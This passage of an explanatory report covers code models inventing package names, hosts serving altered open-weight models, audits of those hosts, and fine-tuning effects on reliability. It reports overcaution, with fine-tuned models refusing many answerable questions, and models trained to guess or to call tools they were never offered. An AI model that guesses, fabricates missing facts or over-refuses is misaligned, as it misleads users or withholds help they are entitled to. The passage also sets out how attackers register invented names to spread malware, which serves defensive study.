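There is some evidence that people install packages whose names a model invented. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher named Lanyado published a harmless package under one such name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems that copy or scan the registry add to download counts, so the number of people who trusted a model's advice was probably much smaller.

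Agents may make this worse because they can choose and install a package in the same task. Many products ask the user for permission first, but Mozilla reports that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time. A user who approves an installation by default has probably not looked up the package.

### What Spracklen and colleagues measured in 2024

Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. On average, the commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and the open-weight models invented 21.7%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates do not describe what a programmer would get from a leading model today.

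Some of the questions were popular ones from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. For the rest, the researchers had a model turn each description of a widely downloaded package into a request for code that would do the same job.

Code alone doesn't always show which package it needs, because a package's name in the code can differ from its name in the registry. *We Have a Package for You!* therefore identified packages in three ways. The researchers looked for installation commands in each answer, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it separately which packages would help with the original task. They then compared the names with lists copied from both registries in January 2024.

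The models recommended 2.23 million packages, counting repeats, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct invented names. The true figures may be higher, because an invented name that someone had already registered by January 2024 would have counted as real.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The best open-weight model, the smallest DeepSeek model at 1.3 billion parameters, had a rate of 13.63%. Every closed model did better than every open-weight one, but this comparison has the same weakness as the ones based on general factual tests. All three closed models came from OpenAI, and most of the 13 open-weight models had 34 billion parameters or fewer. The open-weight models were also quantized. The researchers expected this to have little effect on accuracy and thought it reflected how people usually run such models, but the study didn't compare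 them with unquantized versions.

Many of the errors were repeatable. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can predict the names that persist, so two models that invent packages at the same rate could pose quite different risks.

Different models usually invented different names, and 81% of the names never appeared in more than one model's output. An attacker would therefore have had to study each model separately.

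Most of the invented package names were not misspellings of real ones, so a spelling checker would have caught few of them. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name, while almost half differed by six or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for Python. Almost none were packages that had once existed and later disappeared.

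A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each word. High temperatures made the errors much more common, to the point where open-weight models named more invented packages than real ones. Restricting the choice to the most probable words slightly raised the error rate on average. For many of these errors, the invented name is the model's most probable answer.

### Has the gap closed?

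In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, one of them open-weight, and collected 199,840 answers. In November he checked every suspicious package name against the live registries. The table gives the results in two forms because models differ in how many packages they mention and how often they answer.

| Model | Weights | Invented packages, as a share of all mentions | Answers with at least one invented package |
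|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Closed | 5.02% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek V3.2 ranks in the middle of the closed models on both measures. The differences among DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini in the first column are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini comes last in one column and first in the other mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. An answer without code can't recommend a false package, but it also gives the developer little help.

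This is good evidence that an open-weight model can match closed ones on this kind of error, but weaker evidence about open-weight models in general, because Churilov tested only one. DeepSeek's service also does not tie a model name to a fixed version, and it returned the label of a newer model during the test, so some answers may have come from that model. All five models now have successors.

The comparison with 2024 also needs care, because Churilov took package names from installation commands and the code itself, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages, which may lead a model to invent more. But the closed models had similar rates in both studies, so the change in method is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 21.7% to 4.8% for open-weight models. Model size is a more plausible explanation, since DeepSeek V3.2 is many times larger than any model in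 the 2024 group. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of invented packages that were about a quarter higher. Many of the supposed inventions were correct code that used a real package under a different name from the one in the registry. Anyone who automates this check can make the same mistake and reject good code.

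The result differs from AA-Omniscience, where the leading open-weight models still trail. One likely reason is that AA-Omniscience tests obscure facts, while a programmer's question often has several acceptable packages, so a model can stick to well-known ones. Spracklen and colleagues found that models recommending a smaller range of packages also invented fewer.

Small models have not caught up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including small open-weight ones, and found that 24.7% of the Python package names they generated did not exist. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented about 48% of its package names (48,330 of 100,896). The high average may partly reflect the models' age, since one of the eight, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, appears to be the same one that Spracklen and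 colleagues tested.

So in 2026 the large difference seems to be between leading models and small ones. Someone who chooses an open-weight model because it will run on a laptop still faces roughly the 2024 problem, while a company that rents a large open-weight model from a host may not face it at all. Private use of small models is also missing from the traffic data.

Other programming languages have had less attention. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends the work to Rust, and notes that both the Spracklen study and *Importing Phantoms* (2025) found that error rates depend on the model, its size and the language. Which language has more errors can also change over time. In 2024, models made more of these errors in JavaScript than in Python, but all five models Churilov tested made more in Python.

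Churilov did not test coding agents, which can look things up before they answer. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company TrendAI, compared agents with models working alone on 100 tasks. The agents, which could reason at length and search the web, invented packages about half as often. They still produced one or two false names on some complicated tasks, especially those that called for several unfamiliar packages. A hundred tasks are too few to estimate a low error rate precisely, and searching the web is a less direct way to check that a package exists than looking it up in the registry.

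### What reduces the errors, and at what cost

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open-weight models. The first was *retrieval*, which means finding relevant information and adding it to the question. They built a database from the 20,000 most popular Python packages and gave the model the five entries that best matched each request. The second was to ask the model whether the packages it had suggested were real and, if the answer was no, to make it try again, up to five times. The third was to fine-tune the model on earlier answers from which they had removed every invented package.

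| Remedy | DeepSeek, 6.7 billion parameters | CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Asking the model to check itself | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three together | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning worked best by far and brought the DeepSeek model's error rate below those of the OpenAI models in the same study. This suggests that the 2024 gap came from training rather than openness, since the weights remained public throughout. But the training examples came from the same experiment that produced the original rates, so the improvement might be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

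After fine-tuning, the share of standard programming problems that DeepSeek solved at the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's share fell less, from 19.6% to 16.4%, but it started much lower. According to the study's abstract, the remedies reduced invented packages "while maintaining code quality", which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek solving half as many problems. A fine-tuner who measured only invented packages would have missed this decline and counted the result as a success.

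Self-checking depends on whether the model can distinguish package names it invented from real ones. DeepSeek could do so more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama classified most names as valid, including false ones, so having it check its own output hardly helped. An integrator would need to test self-checking on its own model before relying on it.

Retrieval was still effective in the 2026 study of eight models, where it cut the rate of hallucinated package names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, about the same proportional reduction as for CodeLlama two years earlier. Always taking the most probable word reduced the rate to 19.3%, and self-checking reduced it to 19.0%. But some specialised methods of choosing words increased the rate, including one called DoLa, which raised it to 32.3%. A technique that reduces hallucination on general questions may not do so for package names.

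*PackMonitor* (2026) blocks nonexistent package names as the model generates them, and *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) proposes altering the model's weights. Both approaches need more control than customers of a closed service usually have. With an open-weight model, a fine-tuner can edit the weights and a host can change how its copy generates text, without waiting for the developer. Publishing the weights can therefore help others correct this kind of error, if they have the skill to make the change and test the result.

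### What a registry check catches

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to look up every package before recommending it. This almost eliminates recommendations of packages that don't exist, but it can't detect an invented name that someone has since registered.

Churilov's data allow a rough estimate of how many would get through. His five models invented 2,282 distinct names, and within about six months people had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. Suppose that one model invents 5% of its packages, as the leading models do, and another invents 25%, as the small ones do. If the invented names that people register come up about as often as the others, then for every 100,000 packages that each model suggests:

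| | Model that invents 5% | Model that invents 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Stopped because no such package exists | 4,945 | 24,725 |
| Passed because someone has registered the name | 55 | 275 |
| Share of all suggestions that are invented and still reach the user | 0.055% | 0.275% |

The registry check cuts the rate of false names reaching the user by about 99% for both models. The difference between the models falls from 20 percentage points to 0.22, and a small model with the check shows its user far fewer false names than a leading model without it. An integrator can therefore reduce this type of error more by adding the check than by switching models.

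But the check provides much less security than these numbers suggest. The names it stops would have failed to install anyway, because an installation command also looks up the package in the registry. The 55 or 275 names that pass are the only ones an attacker could have used. As Spracklen told Communications of the ACM, once a malicious actor has published a package, it is on the master list too. The check is still convenient, because the assistant can look for another package before the programmer sees an error.

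Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that an attacker can supply convincing documentation with a package, so a programmer who looks it up may find nothing suspicious and approve it. The same weakness affects training, because a developer that uses the registry to decide which of a model's answers are correct will reward an invented name if someone has already registered it.

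The 1.1% could also overstate or understate the danger. Some of the people who registered names may have been researchers or defenders trying to keep them away from attackers. Churilov found malware in the records of one of the 25 and didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. On the other hand, at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

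More importantly, the estimate wrongly treats all invented names as equally common. All five models invented the same 104 names, which make up less than 5% of all the invented names but about 42% of the times the models mentioned an invented package. If someone registered all 104, about 2,100 of the 5,000 invented packages in the first column would pass the check instead of 55. That is an upper limit, because npm doesn't let outsiders register four of the names and PyPI also blocks certain names.

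So far attackers don't seem to be collecting these names on a large scale. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April 2026 and stayed available for about six months. People registered 1 of the 104 names on the current version of the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, which is about 1% in each case. The comparison could have detected only a large rise, to roughly 10%, so it can't rule out a modest one.

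Better protection requires checking more than whether a package exists. Woodbridge (2026) recommends a *cooldown*, a setting that makes the installation tool ignore anything published within a recent period, such as the past week. This gives other people time to find and report malware in a new package. It wouldn't stop an attacker who registers a name and waits, and it delays genuine updates, including urgent security fixes.

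A company can instead keep its own list of approved packages. Spracklen and colleagues describe firms that run private registries and pay specialists to examine what goes into them. An invented package name then fails to install even if an attacker has registered it, unless someone has added it to the list by mistake. But a programmer who needs a package that isn't on the list has to wait for someone to review it, and even a list of the 20,000 most popular Python packages would cover only about 2% of those on PyPI.

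These measures work the same way whether or not the model's weights are public, so they apply equally to Claude, DeepSeek or a small model on a laptop. They are the job of the integrator, or of the company whose programmers use the product. A bad model still makes them more time-consuming, because the programmer has to go back and look for a real package more often. They also don't help when a model recommends a real, approved package that does the wrong job, an error that none of these studies counted.

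## Why does the same open model behave differently depending on who runs it?

Two hosts can sell the same open-weight model under the same name and return answers of different quality. The differences seem to come mostly from settings and software, and only occasionally from a host running a different model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 *endpoints* (each one host's offering of one model) on OpenRouter in October 2026. At 92 of them, the answers matched the advertised model better than any of 93 other models, and only one endpoint was clearly running something else. But *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of hosts offering the same model and could tell the two hosts apart in 14 pairs.

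### What a host can change

The simplest setting to get wrong is the temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives the right token a probability of 90% and one wrong token 10%, it will pick the wrong one 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 25% of the time at a temperature of 2. A related setting, *top-p*, discards the least probable tokens. At 0.95, the software picks only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

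A host can also decide whether the model reasons before it answers. Parikh tested DeepSeek V4 Flash at 15 endpoints. It reasoned on almost every request at 11 of them, on no requests at three, and on 38% of requests at one. Kimi K3's scores at different reasoning settings show how much this can matter. Some hosts also insert their own instructions before the user's question, which can change the answer without leaving any trace in the reply.

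Quantization causes errors by rounding a model's weights. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, so each weight moves to the nearest available value and the model's probabilities shift. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured the effect on package hallucination and found a moderate increase at 8 bits and a much larger one at 4 bits. On one set of problems, the share of packages that a model with 0.5 billion parameters invented rose from 54% to 99%.

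Larger models seem to tolerate mild quantization better. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models with their 8-bit versions on four standard tests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost less than a point on each test, while the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 20% to 15% on a mathematics test. Spracklen and colleagues assumed that quantization would have little effect on their 2024 results, but *Secure or Suspect?* makes that doubtful. Some of the gap they found between open-weight and closed models may have come from quantization rather than from the published weights.

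The serving software can affect a model's answers even when the weights and settings are the same. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may then pick a different one, which affects the rest of the answer. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on several serving programs with identical weights, settings and hardware. One model solved 78% of a set of maths problems with the reference program and 62% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

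Factual recall changed much less. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, no model's score varied by more than 1.4 points between programs. But most of the scores were low, so one model lost a fifth of its score when it fell from 4.9 to 3.9. Pape and colleagues found that models that reason at length diverged earliest from the reference, probably because a long chain of reasoning gives a small difference more chances to affect the result.

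*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts also set different limits on how much text a model can take in at once. If a contract exceeds the limit, the host may reject it, or software between the user and the model may drop part of it. If part is dropped, the user will get an unfaithful summary that omits those clauses, even though the model might have handled the whole contract well. A low limit on reply length can also cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer.

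Finally, a host can run a different model from the one it advertises. The one clear case in Parikh's audit was an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers resembled those of Google's Gemma 4, and 90 of the 94 models in the comparison matched them better than Maverick did. Its replies also gave its name as Gemma 4. Model families split text into tokens differently, and the billed token counts matched Gemma's. Parikh doesn't establish whether the host did this deliberately. Of the other three mismatches, one was consistent with the right model running with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh couldn't resolve the remaining two.

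### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI began testing other companies' copies of its models after users complained about *tool calls*. A model calls a tool, such as a web search, by writing structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The host's software must recognise this text and pass it on so that the integrator's product can run the search. If a serving fault makes the call fail, the model may have to answer from memory a question it could have looked up.

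Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It uses two measures. The first, *F1*, shows how closely a host agrees with Moonshot about when to call a tool:

F1 = 2 × (requests on which both called a tool) / (the host's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls)

The second is the share of the host's tool calls that are in a valid format. It doesn't measure whether calling the tool was a good idea.

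Moonshot published these results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, from a test on 15 November 2025:

| Host or software | Tool calls | Valid format | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM (serving software) | 1,325 | 76% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
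| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Moonshot's own service averaged an F1 of only 84% when compared with itself, because the model picks tokens partly at random, so Moonshot treats anything above 80% as acceptable. Nebius's copy scored well below that. Its F1 implies that it called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests on which Moonshot's service did. Groq's calls were all valid, but it also missed many that Moonshot's service made, which a customer checking only the format would not have noticed.

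A host that runs one model well may not run another well. On the same day, 100% of DeepInfra's calls for this model were valid, compared with 87% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These results are more than a year old, and the hosts may have fixed the faults since.

After releasing K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI received reports of strange benchmark scores. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of these cases. The company changed its own service to enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. It then noticed a stark difference between its own service and an outside host on another benchmark, tested more hosts, and found that such differences were widespread.

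Moonshot released a broader set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6 in 2026. It has six parts:

- A settings check sends requests with forbidden values, such as the wrong temperature, and a host passes only if it rejects them. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that a host which silently accepts them may return degraded answers.
- OCRBench is a five-minute test of reading text in images.
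- MMMU Pro tests whether the host prepares many kinds of image correctly.
- AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, requires very long answers, which reveal memory faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss.
- The tool-call test uses the two measures above.
- SWE-Bench gives the model complete programming tasks. Moonshot hasn't published its version of this test.

Running all six parts of the verifier takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of the parts is designed to measure factual recall or abstention, so passing them all would not show that a host's copy invents no more facts than the original. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) points out that the verifier also covers only one family of models.

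Moonshot has a commercial interest in the results, since it competes with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents them next to a recommendation of the company's own service. The F1 measure also favours Moonshot by design, because it treats the company's own decisions as correct. A host whose copy called tools more sensibly than Moonshot's would lose points where its decisions differed. But several competitors got perfect format scores, and Moonshot published the test program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its result can repeat much of the test.

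### How formatting faults broke most tool calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what caused one bad result. vLLM is free serving software that anyone can use to run a model. When an engineer first ran Kimi K2 on it, the 4,000 test requests produced only 218 valid tool calls. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286.

Two of the causes involved the *chat template*. A model receives a conversation as one long text, and the template, a small program published with the weights, marks where each turn begins. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the text instead of replying. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the options explicitly declared in its code, and Moonshot's code hadn't declared the option that adds this marker. The second fault occurred when an earlier message was empty. vLLM converted it into a list, which the template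 wasn't built to handle, and a fragment of code ended up in the conversation.

The third cause was vLLM's parser, the part that recognises tool calls in the model's output. It required names in the form "functions.search:2". When earlier messages used another format, the model sometimes copied it and wrote "search:2", and the parser discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting the names in earlier messages before the model receives them.

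After the fixes, the test produced 1,007 valid calls, although the account also gives the number as 971. F1 was 83.6%, about as close a match to Moonshot's service as that service gets to itself when the test is repeated. But the share of calls in a valid format had fallen from 88% of 248 calls to 76% of 1,325. The model now called tools when it should, which revealed that it sometimes called tools the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents this, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

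It would be hard to blame a host for the original failure, because a host that ran Moonshot's files unchanged on standard software would have had a badly broken model. Moonshot corrected the first two faults in its published files, and the engineer also proposed changes to vLLM. A host that still used the old files after the correction would have a weaker excuse.

### Checking a host from the outside

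Because the weights are public, an outside auditor can run the authentic model and compare its answers with a host's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin set out the basic method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to both and measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two texts match. The test statistic is the average similarity among the host's answers, plus the average among the authentic model's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups. It should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the groups and recalculates the statistic to judge whether the original result is too large to be chance.

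Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Quantization, an added instruction or different software could each cause such a difference, so the finding doesn't mean that 11 hosts had swapped the model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the host for each prompt. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the authentic weights, scores these and the host's answer by how improbable their words are under the model, and then finds where the host's answer ranks among the 100. If the host runs the same model, its answers should be equally likely to fall at any rank, so over 100 prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes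 it harder for a dishonest host to recognise the audit and send those requests to the real model.

The *power* of such a test is the chance that it flags a host that has changed the model. Zhu and colleagues averaged this over every share of requests that a host might send to a quantized copy. For three small models, the average power was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit copies. For 8-bit copies it was between 5% and 13%, barely above the test's 5% chance of flagging an honest host. So these tests are worst at detecting the mildest quantization, which probably also does the least harm.

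Tests can also raise false alarms. Gao and colleagues' method flagged a Mistral model at one host every time, only because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

Cai and colleagues tried several other approaches to detecting a changed model, and most did badly:

- Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling 8-bit copies from the originals.
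- Asking the model about its size or precision produced a correct answer less than 5% of the time.
- When a host diverted only 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy, the test of Gao and colleagues did no better than chance.
- With the temperature at zero, which should make answers repeatable, no host's output exactly matched a local copy's on any of 100 questions.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens are much better evidence than the text it generates, but many hosts don't disclose them. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution. A secure area of the processor can certify which software and weights it is running, which reduces throughput by less than 3% on a busy server. But the host has to agree to install this hardware, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

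Honest hosts vary so much that a strict test will flag many of them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) first adjust for the host's apparent temperature, then count the answers that are still very improbable under the claimed model. They set the threshold by running the authentic weights with 16 to 19 combinations of legitimate settings. At 26 ordinary endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. When a host diverted 10% of 200 requests to another model, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Once adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate settings, the two older tests caught no substitutions in the set-ups where Mei and colleagues compared them.

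Even this method misses a lot. It almost never detected one deployment of the previous version of the same Qwen model when the answers were long. Endpoints running 4-bit weights nearly always passed when the answers were short. A customer who paid for full precision could see the endpoint pass the audit and still get a model that invents more package names.

Other recent methods don't require the auditor to run the weights. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for random numbers, which each model produces with its own biases. When a host diverted 30% of requests to another model, their test detected it 85% of the time, but only after they excluded 54 of 272 model pairs as too similar to distinguish. Parikh uses one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound". With 40 answers, this method identified the right model out of 94 about 92% of the time, and the audit of OpenRouter cost $7.20. Such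 response patterns can also suggest which base model is behind a fine-tune.

Parikh's results help explain why the audits seem to disagree about how common the problem is. A second test in the same study compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and flagged 22 of the 96 as different. Eighteen of those 22 were still running the advertised model. An audit that looks for any difference will therefore find many more problems than one that looks for the wrong model. But the 92 matches don't rule out quantization or a host that sends a small share of requests to a different model, because most answers would still resemble those of the right model.

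### What public weights change

Only the developer of a closed model has its weights, so customers have no authentic copy to compare with the service. Fingerprints can show that the answers have changed since last month, or that a reseller is offering something else under the model's name, but not whether the developer is running the model it tested and advertised.

Closed services also change what reaches the model. Parikh sent Grok 4.7 a one-line question that counts as 12 tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and was billed for 1,247. Either Grok's developer or OpenRouter had probably added over a thousand tokens of unseen text before the question, but Parikh couldn't tell which company had done it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that closed models' accuracy differed between the programmers' interface and the chatbot. Accuracy varied little between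 accounts, so the companies probably weren't just sending different customers to different versions. A benchmark score for a closed model may therefore not describe the product most people use.

Releasing a model's weights lets many more companies introduce faults. Moonshot AI concludes that the more open the weights and the more varied the hosts, "the less controllable the quality becomes". A closed developer can make the same mistakes with templates and settings, but it only has to correct its own service. Outside hosts can follow a developer's recommended settings only if the developer has published them.

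Auditing is also less practical for the largest models. Zhu and colleagues tested models with 2 to 11 billion parameters, and Mei and colleagues tested two with about 30 billion. Few customers could run their own copy of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The rest would have to rely on someone else's audit or use the developer's service as the reference, which means trusting the developer again.

Still, an investigator can use public weights to work out who caused an error. Suppose the coding assistant from the first section recommends a package that doesn't exist. The investigator can run the same request on the published weights many times, with the developer's recommended settings. If the nonexistent package appears about as often as it does with the host's copy, the host probably isn't to blame. If it almost never appears, the investigator can change the precision, the template and the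 software one at a time until it does. This works only if the integrator kept the full request and a record of which host answered it, because a router such as OpenRouter may send the next identical request to a different company.

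## What does fine-tuning change, and can anyone tell which model a product is built on?

Fine-tuning can make a model much more or much less reliable than its base, so test results for the base are a poor guide to the fine-tuned model. Buyers may not know which base a product uses. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. People discovered the connection because Cursor had left an identifier visible. Statistical tests can also reveal a model's base, but researchers have tried them mainly on much smaller models that had less additional training.

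### Learning new facts can damage old ones

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the fine-tuner gives the model example questions with good answers and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers. A company might do this to teach a model its product catalogue. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning affects a model's recall of facts it has already learned. They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each question many times and treated a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts and tested each copy on other questions.

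The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they got worse at the other questions as they did so. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of training examples that were known facts the model had learned to answer, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. Learning a training set made up entirely of unknown facts would therefore lower accuracy by about 8 points, while learning one made up entirely of known facts would raise it by about 7.

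Most of the harm came late in training. A copy trained only on unknown facts still answered 96% of the questions the original had known best when training stopped at the best point, but only 56% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but by then the model has learned few of the new facts, and teaching it those facts may have been the reason for fine-tuning.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell from 93% to 78%. A copy trained only on the known facts scored 96%, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

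New facts seem to interfere with similar old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, it could learn a million facts with almost no loss of existing knowledge, so limited capacity alone does not explain the mistakes.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model when its probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. They also tested a more realistic set of 15,000 general instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on this set left the model 2.6 points below its starting accuracy on known facts, while fine-tuning with the penalty left it 3.1 points above. A careful fine-tuner can therefore avoid much of the harm, but a buyer can't tell from the base model's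 name whether the fine-tuner was careful.

### Fewer false statements, and fewer answers

A fine-tuner can also edit the training answers to remove claims the base model doesn't seem to know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) had another model write five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answered each question twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. The other model then rewrote the training answer without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

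The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on the original answers and the rewritten ones, then asked each version for 500 short biographies. The table also includes Alibaba's own finished version of the model. The values for unsupported claims are approximate, calculated from the published figures.

| | Original answers | Rewritten answers | Alibaba's version |
|---|---|---|---|
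| Refusals, out of 500 | 4 | 252 | 243 |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 5,061 | 2,561 | 6,100 |
| Claims not supported | 9,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% | 60.5% |

Rewriting the answers removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts every refusal as fully correct, which rose from 34% to 76%. The model had mostly learned to decline, but someone who saw only that score could easily conclude that it had learned a great deal about the people in question.

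Other attempts to teach abstention have had a similar drawback. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared fine-tunes with their base models on 1,000 questions that require combining supplied documents with recall. A 3-billion-parameter fine-tune correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and the share of all answerable questions it got right fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as its base.

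*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a model of the same size, which became better at abstaining and more accurate on answerable questions, with only a modest increase in unnecessary refusals. *DeclineCraft* tested that model too and found that its gain in abstention came from attempting fewer answerable questions. Both results may be right because the two papers used different questions, but a fine-tuner can't assume that an improvement on one set will hold on another.

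### Training that rewards guessing

Many recent models learn to reason through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem and a program rewards it if the answer is right. The usual scheme encourages guessing, as ordinary benchmarks do, because it gives no reward for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open-weight models in this way on competition maths problems. Refusals on unanswerable questions fell, in some cases by 80% or more. One Qwen model with 7 billion parameters refused only 8% of a set of unanswerable maths problems. When Song and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the same model refused 85% of the set. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although all its training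 problems were mathematical. Its accuracy on ordinary school maths problems fell from 90% to 85%.

Finished models show the effect too. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the models they were fine-tuned from. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, but omits the dog's weight. The reasoning models abstained on such questions 24% less often on average, and often made up the missing information. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer training methods may reward abstention.

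This matters for coding agents because developers train many of them to complete tasks that a program can check. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) summarises experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to call a tool when they had none or only an irrelevant one. The effect appeared even after training only on school maths.

Fine-tuning can also make one model safer and a closely related one less safe. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) measured how often models gave unsafe answers to medical questions, which is different from how often they gave false ones. One medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B had an unsafe answer rate 59.6 percentage points higher than the model it started from. Another lowered the rate from 59.7% to 23.9%, apparently because its makers had included examples about safety. The two can't have started from the same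 weights, since adding 59.6 points to 59.7% would give more than 100%. But knowing only that both were built on Llama 3.1 8B, no one could have predicted which would be safer.

When Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek, the results were mixed in a different way. The model invented far fewer packages but solved half as many programming problems. A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, so a fine-tuner has to repeat the test after changing them.

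### How Cursor disclosed the base of Composer 2

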